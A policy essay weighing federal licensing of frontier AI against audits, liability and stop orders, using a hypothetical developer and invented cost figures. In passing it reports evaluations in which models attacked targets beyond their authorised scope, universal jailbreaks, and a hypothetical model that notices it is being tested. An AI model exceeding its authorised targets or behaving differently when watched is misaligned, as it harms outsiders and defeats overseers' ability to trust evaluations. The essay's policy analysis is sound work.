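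Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can differ. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Another model, Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while OpenAI reported that Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking when it tested a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters. TNW reported on 28 September that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

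Both results may be accurate, because the tasks were different. But an agency that licensed models for staying within scope would have approved Astra on OpenAI's test and had good reason to refuse it on the Institute's. The agency should give the Institute's result more weight, because one test in which a model attacks outsiders is enough to show that this can happen. A test with no attack shows little about what the model would do in other situations. Tests can therefore support a refusal much better than an approval.

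The 2024 bill's requirement to forecast a model's capabilities before training is even more demanding. OpenAI admits that it was "puzzled" by Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 scores even though Sol was already trained. A wrong forecast could still be useful if the permit required Aldgate to stop and investigate whenever a result exceeded the forecast. That condition is easy to check, whereas scoring developers on a "theory predicting" capabilities would reward whoever wrote the most persuasive theory.

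The 2025 bill leaves the judgement to auditors, who must certify that a developer has "sufficient safeguards". The Center for AI Policy's announcement doesn't define "sufficient", and the auditors have few established practices to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, refers to "the nascent state of frontier mitigations" and documents their known limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI has developed faster than the institutions needed to check that it works "safely and as advertised".

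Green-Lowe concedes that his bill can't guarantee safety, but he claims it would catch many of the flaws most likely to cause accidental catastrophes in the next few years. He points out that companies often give evaluators an unfinished model and too little time, because no law requires an evaluation. Mandatory audits would help. METR notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on its private information, although METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. Better access and more independence would make tests more reliable, but an auditor would still need to know how much safety is enough.

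Security against theft is easier to judge. Thezvi thought the 2024 bill's criteria for hardware permits would be good if officials applied them objectively and with thresholds. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, all of which enforce common standards. But the regime it proposes for AI would draw on federal security standards "if developed", so the government still has work to do.

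### What government testers have established

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longer public record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. The time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes with one model to more than seven hours with another released six months later. An agency could license models on a measure like that, but someone would have to decide how many hours are enough.

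In a similar comparison, CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while the American reference models complied with 8%. The difference is large enough to be convincing, but it doesn't establish that an 8% compliance rate is safe.

The government's work on the 2026 releases is much harder to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and the Cato Institute called the arrangement "an informal, ad hoc evaluation process". Outsiders can't tell whether officials found a danger in GPT-5.6 or only wanted more time to examine it. METR reported that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but the administration was worried about hacking, so METR's finding doesn't show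 that the hold was wrong.

Money explains some of the difference between the two institutes. The British institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. At $250,000 a person, the full amount would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. CAISI's legal status is also insecure. The Commerce Secretary created it, and a draft bill would write it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

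Narrow scope helps with staffing, as it does with delay. If five companies each released seven models a year and each test took 30 days, a staff of 40 could assign 13 or 14 people to each model being tested. A narrow bill could therefore make testing feasible to staff, but the testers would still have no way to prove that a model is safe.

### Keeping early standards from hardening

FrontierMath shows why people worry about setting standards too early. A statute that named the version available in April 2026 would have made a test with many wrong answers a legal standard. But a licensing law needn't name a test; the 2024 bill would let the agency set its own criteria and require it to update them at least once a year. Thezvi saw the appeal of this approach, but also the risk that the agency would keep adding requirements, fall under the industry's influence or write "outright nonsense".

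The FRONTIER Act would also leave the details to regulation. Rep. Trahan's office says that regulators would set minimum requirements by rule and that company frameworks would incorporate widely accepted practices. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that relying on outside experts for technical decisions makes it "especially resilient" to changes in AI. The bill would probably adapt better than a statute that specifies test scores, but the experts can't adopt accepted practices before the field has developed them.

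Flexible standards strengthen the objection that licensing gives the agency too much discretion. Congress could limit that discretion and still keep the tests current by listing the harms in the statute, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and letting the agency revise the tests for them. A company that had already applied for a license would be judged by the old test unless the agency persuaded a court that the test missed a serious danger.

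According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to start testing and 360 days to propose a permanent system, possibly including licensing, based on the results. Testing first answers the complaint that standards would come too early, but a lab that released a model every 49 days would release seven before the proposal was due. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, warned that testing before release "is not enough" and wanted developers to report what goes wrong afterwards.

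Not every developer thinks the tests are too poor to enforce. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic proposed a regime in June 2026, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's blueprint gives the evaluator no such power, and the Institute says of it that "Most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built", including the definitions of its thresholds.

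### Who should bear the burden of proof

Supporters of licensing can reply that if nobody knows whether a model is safe, nobody should release it. The Center for AI Policy makes a version of this argument for its 2025 bill. Green-Lowe says it is unreasonable "to bet the world's future" on every developer always being perfectly responsible.

Anyone who would refuse a license because nobody has shown a model to be safe must also assume that the developer should lose when the evidence can't settle the question. Critics who say that a model should go on sale because nobody has shown it to be dangerous must assume the opposite, that the government should lose. Better tests would leave fewer cases in doubt, but who should lose the remaining ones would still depend on how much harm would come from licensing a dangerous model and from blocking a safe one.

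Suppose that refusing Aldgate's model would cost the company and its customers $10 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the refusal would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above one in 1,000. A 60-day wait for testing would cost less, about $1.6 billion if the model would have been useful for a year. If testing has an even chance of finding the danger, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above roughly one in 3,000. If testing would find the danger only one time in ten, that threshold rises to one in 600, which makes a review harder to justify than an outright refusal.

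These figures are invented, and none of the tests described above gives the real probability. The 3/n formula gives an upper limit on how often a model fails, not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A supporter of licensing who treats every unproven danger as likely could justify refusing any frontier model forever. But Aldgate can still sell its model later if the agency was too cautious, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer for the worst dangers, but not for every fault.

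### A model that nobody can clear

In a hypothetical case, Aldgate's model passes all 3,000 tests, but its output sometimes includes remarks that it seems to be in a test, and experts need seven hours to get around its safeguards. Nobody can show that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, and the bills would treat it quite differently from one another.

| Bill | What somebody must show | Likely result |
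|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | Aldgate must offer evidence that the model is robustly aligned | Refusal, or approval with strict conditions |
| 2025 model bill | An auditor must certify sufficient safeguards, and the federal office must be satisfied | Depends on what "sufficient" means |
| S. 5616 | To prohibit the model, the Under Secretary must find weapons or cyber risks that Aldgate hasn't sufficiently mitigated | Release |
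| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Aldgate must only take part in the testing | Release |

The critics have a point about the 2024 bill. The agency would refuse a model without having found a definite fault in it, and Aldgate could do little with existing methods to change that decision. But without an agency, Aldgate itself would decide whether the model is safe enough, using the same poor tests, after spending $1.5 billion on a model that earns nothing until release.

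A limited permit might be the best answer in this case. The 2024 bill ties each deployment permit to a specific set of users, and thezvi suggested looser standards for narrow permits such as research. If a thousand vetted customers each made 3,000 requests under close monitoring, Aldgate would have three million real uses to learn from. But vetted customers are less inventive than criminals, and a model that would misbehave only when given a better opportunity would also pass this trial. An open-weight developer couldn't use such a permit.

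The objection therefore holds against any licence that requires proof that a frontier model is safe. If a licence requires only things an official can check, such as security against theft, completed tests, a working means of shutdown and a limited first release, then whether the objection holds depends on how the requirements are drafted. Aldgate could earn that licence today, but it would show only that the company had taken those precautions, so neither Aldgate nor the government could honestly tell the public that the model was safe.

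## Whether audits, liability or stop orders would do the job instead

The industry's last objection is that disclosure, audits, liability and existing agencies would reduce the risk as much as licensing would, at a lower cost. For example, if the best available licence would show only that Aldgate had taken certain precautions, an auditor could check them without making the company wait for permission. A licensing bill's narrow scope does not disprove the claim about risk or the claim about cost, because a law could apply any of these alternatives to the same five developers.

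### What companies proposed in 2026

By 2026 some of the largest American developers were asking for federal rules, though not for licensing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint released on 2 June, asked Congress to make developers test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect unreleased weights from theft. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. In September OpenAI again called for mandatory national rules.

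The blueprint's most demanding proposal is that CAISI evaluate models before release, though it could not use the evaluation to block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. The law would specify which updates needed a new evaluation, and the evaluation requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

OpenAI wants developers to remain responsible for deployment decisions and be held accountable through transparency and reporting rules. But it also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", which is hard to reconcile with letting the company that built a model decide whether to release it.

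Anthropic was willing to go further, and its June proposal would have let the government block a model that failed testing. In October the company circulated a draft bill in Congress, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

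An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's proposals from earlier in the year, but it looks narrower than those proposals. A model can fail a safety test without posing an imminent risk to 50 people, and the government would now have to persuade a judge. The draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after the nineteen-day hold on Mythos and Fable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

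Google and Meta made a weaker commitment. Their chief executives joined those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia in signing an accord with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company that skipped its audit would not be breaking the law.

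The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has focused on which government should make the rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that its president, Matt Schruers, argued for a single national approach at a panel in December. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument also gives no reason to prefer audits to licences, because a single national rule requiring either would spare companies the cost of following fifty different ones.

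### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It followed their June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Industry complained about the draft's audit rules. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

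The FRONTIER Act puts developers into three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. Revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
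| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

Aldgate would be in the middle tier unless its revenue over three years passed $5 billion. Under this revenue test, a newcomer with $10 billion to spend but no sales would be in the lowest tier, where it would have to publish a report on its model but wouldn't need an auditor.

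A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while a very large developer's licensed auditor also judges whether the framework is good enough. If Aldgate's framework promised to test only for biological risks and met the government's minimum requirements, the company could pass its yearly audit while ignoring a serious hacking risk. Those requirements therefore matter a great deal for the middle tier, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write them.

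A licensed auditor who finds a weakness recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the auditor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the results within 30 days of the original report. No clause expressly obliges the developer to make the correction, although later regulations could. If the auditor decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

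The Act defines catastrophic risk much as Anthropic's draft does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it covers more causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and theft or extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

The Secretary can stop a model during development, internal use or release. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order requires a written finding. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one would stop a company's model for 135 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order if a new finding supported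 it.

Orders also cover modified versions of a stopped model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents Aldgate from fine-tuning a stopped model and releasing it under another name. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

This is a stop order rather than a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but filing is enough. The only licences in the Act are for auditors.

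### Which objections to licensing also apply

Audits and stop orders avoid the objection to delay much better than the objections to discretion and measurement.

| Objection to licensing | Does it apply to periodic audits? | Does it apply to stop orders? |
|---|---|---|
| It would reach ordinary developers | No, if only large developers need auditors | No, if they apply only to frontier models |
| Costs fall hardest on newcomers | Yes, above the spending threshold | Only once an order comes, but an order could ruin a newcomer |
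| Officials have too much discretion | Partly, since officials decide who may be an auditor | Yes |
| Waiting slows research and products | Hardly | Only for a model that officials stop |
| Foreign rivals gain | Hardly | Only while an order lasts |
| Nobody can measure safety | Yes | Yes, but the government must supply evidence of danger |

The FRONTIER Act should largely satisfy critics who worry that coverage will spread, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. But once more efficient training allows developers to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress can extend the law to cover them.

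Audits have fixed costs, as licence applications do. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would take 1.5% of a $1 billion three-year budget and 0.15% of a $10 billion one. Companies also worry about paying for the same audit several times. OpenAI asked for common standards so that an audit for one government could satisfy another. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own audit rules, but in November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would not override state laws that are more protective.

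The discretion objection applies to the Act's provisional orders at least as strongly as to a licence. No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop Aldgate's model for 45 days and let the order lapse, and no judge would decide whether the order was justified. A company that releases a model every 49 days would lose almost a full release cycle. The hearing offers some protection because the Secretary has to justify the order with evidence, but the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days.

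In other respects the Act limits officials' discretion better than the 2024 model bill. Officials must name the danger, state what would end the order and tell Congress within three days. They can't issue a second provisional order over the same activity without materially different facts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

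That exclusivity clause would offer some protection against a repeat of June 2026, depending on the reason officials give. If Commerce controlled exports of a model because it might help foreign hackers, without claiming that catastrophe was imminent, the clause might not apply. A President could then use the weaker justification to avoid the stricter procedure. Conner's proposal would close this gap by applying the same checks whatever authority the President used.

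Measurement is as hard for auditors as for a licensing agency. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, but she told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. The FRONTIER Act also gives licensed auditors an unusual standard, requiring them to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

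Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model meets the standard. Under a literal reading, it would pass even if the developer could remove the whole danger for $60 million and chose not to. An auditor could still recommend the precaution, but the Act's central test wouldn't require it. A drafter could fix this by also requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

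### When liability fails

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations for comparing lawsuits with safety regulation. Two of them usually favour liability. Companies tend to know more than officials about their products' risks and the cost of reducing them, so it can be better to make companies pay for harm and let them choose the precautions. Lawsuits are also cheap to administer, because courts act only after somebody has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to examine every product.

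Both points support the industry. Aldgate's engineers know their model better than any official could, and a licensing agency would spend months on models that never hurt anyone. But Shavell's other two considerations favour regulation. Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or if its victims probably wouldn't win in court.

Suppose Aldgate has $50 billion in assets and owns the model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but Aldgate can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50 million (0.1% × $50 billion). Aldgate would gain by spending $40 million to remove the danger but not by spending $60 million, even though removing it would spare society $1 billion in expected harm.

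A company with assets A, facing a probability p of causing harm H, expects to pay p × A if H exceeds A. If victims have a chance s of winning in court, the figure falls to p × s × A. It could be hard to prove which model helped a terrorist design a pathogen. If victims had even odds of winning, Aldgate's expected loss would be $25 million.

Liability works much better for smaller disasters. Aldgate could pay in full for 50 disasters that each caused $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Liability works worst for newcomers, the companies that critics of licensing most want to spare, because it puts the least pressure on them. A company with $1 billion in assets would face an expected loss of only $1 million from the trillion-dollar risk.

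Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, but no insurer would plausibly cover the missing $950 billion. Nuclear power has the same problem. American plant operators must carry insurance and, after an accident, pay into a shared fund of about $16 billion, but they still need a licence to build and run a reactor.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a cleverer solution, which is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A company would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still could. In Aldgate's case, the uninsured part of the risk has an expected cost of $950 million (0.1% × $950 billion). If the same carelessness had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, damages of $9.5 billion for that accident would restore the full incentive to take care,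 and Aldgate could afford them.

Weil's remedy would improve on ordinary lawsuits, but it works only if a minor accident comes before the catastrophe. A court would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, using the same poor measurements as a licensing agency. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the minor accident cost $10 million, Weil's remedy would be 950 times that amount.

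Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, takes a more conventional approach. According to the National Law Review, it would make developers liable when their AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. This would make some cases easier to win, since someone hacked by a model could cite the law against hacking. The bill would raise s in the formula but would not change A.

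### The Senate's duty of care

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different use of the same legal idea in September, a duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products.

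A duty that officials enforce in advance avoids the problem Shavell identified. American courts often judge carelessness by a test from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Aldgate's precaution would cost $60 million and prevent an expected $1 billion in harm, so omitting it would clearly be unreasonable. If the Secretary can demand the precaution before anything goes wrong, it no longer matters that Aldgate doesn't have a trillion dollars to pay for a disaster, because it can afford the precaution.

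It is hard to decide which precautions are reasonable when nobody knows the probability of disaster. Reuters couldn't establish what the negotiators meant by "reasonable." If a judge thought the chance of disaster was one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $10 million and the $60 million precaution would be excessive. "Reasonable" steps are no easier to measure than the "sufficient" safeguards in the 2025 model bill. But under a "reasonable steps" rule, a company that disagreed with the Secretary could at least release its model while they argued, unless somebody had the power to stop it.

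The negotiators hadn't settled who should have the power to block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Cruz preferred to leave the decision to judges. Reuters reported that the negotiators were considering a role for the federal courts, and that companies could challenge a block in court. If the government needs a judge's approval first, a company can carry on until the judge rules, but if the company has to sue afterwards, its model stays blocked while the case proceeds.

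The talks moved too slowly to produce a law before the November elections. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". In the meantime, Trump had said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign a bill.

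Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. With 56 senators, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most Senate bills require, and 11 to override a veto. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. If a model had to pass such an audit before release, the company would face much the same wait as under a licence.

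AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the main ideas for a bill or on whether to override state laws. Trahan may go ahead with a stricter FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hadn't endorsed her changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a danger the original covers only in general terms. But attracting Republican votes would be harder without Obernolte. The National Law Review lists licensing among the questions that divide Democrats, along with a proposal to give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's.

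### A stop order compared with a licence

A licence delays every model, whereas a stop order doesn't affect harmless ones. But a stop order only works if officials learn of the danger in time. Suppose a company called Aldgate releases a model on 1 March and criminals begin using it to attack hospitals and power stations on 3 March. Aldgate realises this on 5 March. Under the FRONTIER Act it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, because lives are in danger, but it has until 8 March to tell the Commerce Department, which issues the orders. If Commerce hears nothing sooner and then needs two days to act, the attacks could go on for a week. Aldgate might withdraw the model sooner, but a law shouldn't depend on that.

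Going through a judge need not add much delay, because in an emergency federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side. But the government would need enough evidence to persuade the judge, and on the second or third day of an attack it might not have any.

The table compares a disaster that does all its damage within that week with a fraud that victims can recover from. In the fraud, criminals use the model to steal $20 million a day until a stop order ends the thefts after ten days. The probabilities are invented, including the even odds that a licensing review finds the fault. The cost of waiting is the earlier estimate for a model worth $10 billion a year.

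| | Disaster within a week | Recoverable fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model causes it | 0.1% | 10% |
| Loss before a stop order takes effect | $1 trillion | $200 million |
| Expected saving from a licensing review | $500 million | $10 million |
| Cost of a 60-day wait | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost of a 15-day wait | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |

In the fraud case, the stop order is clearly better. Even if the fraud were certain, a review would save only $100 million on average, far less than either wait would cost. Aldgate could also repay the victims, so liability would work as Shavell intended.

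A stop order would come too late to reduce the harm from the disaster. Even so, at the assumed one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, a 60-day licence would cost more than it saved, and it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above about one in 300. A 15-day review would be worthwhile at the assumed chance, provided it found the fault as often as the longer one. Supporters of licensing therefore can't rely only on the size of a possible catastrophe. They also need a fast review that finds real faults, and the evidence that officials could carry one out is weak.

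If Aldgate publishes its weights, a stop order would bind Aldgate and anyone working with it, but strangers who had downloaded the model could continue the fraud. At $20 million a day, the thefts would come to $7.3 billion in a year, and the expected saving from a review would rise from $10 million to $365 million in the first year alone.

Officials can also issue a stop order before release, which would remove much of its disadvantage if they knew enough about the model. The FRONTIER Act doesn't guarantee that they would. A developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of release. A licensed auditor might submit its regular report only every six months, and a company that released a model every 49 days would release three or four in that time. The auditor must send an extra report within seven days of finding that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, but a developer below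 the top tier has no such auditor.

OpenAI's blueprint contains the missing part, an official evaluation before release. If Congress combined that evaluation with the FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model, Aldgate would have to wait while CAISI tested its model. The government could then forbid the release if the tests revealed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be licensing during the evaluation, although Aldgate could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The main difference from the 2025 model bill would be the treatment of a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. Aldgate could release it under the combined law, but under the 2025 bill the company would first have to satisfy an auditor and a federal office that its safeguards were sufficient.
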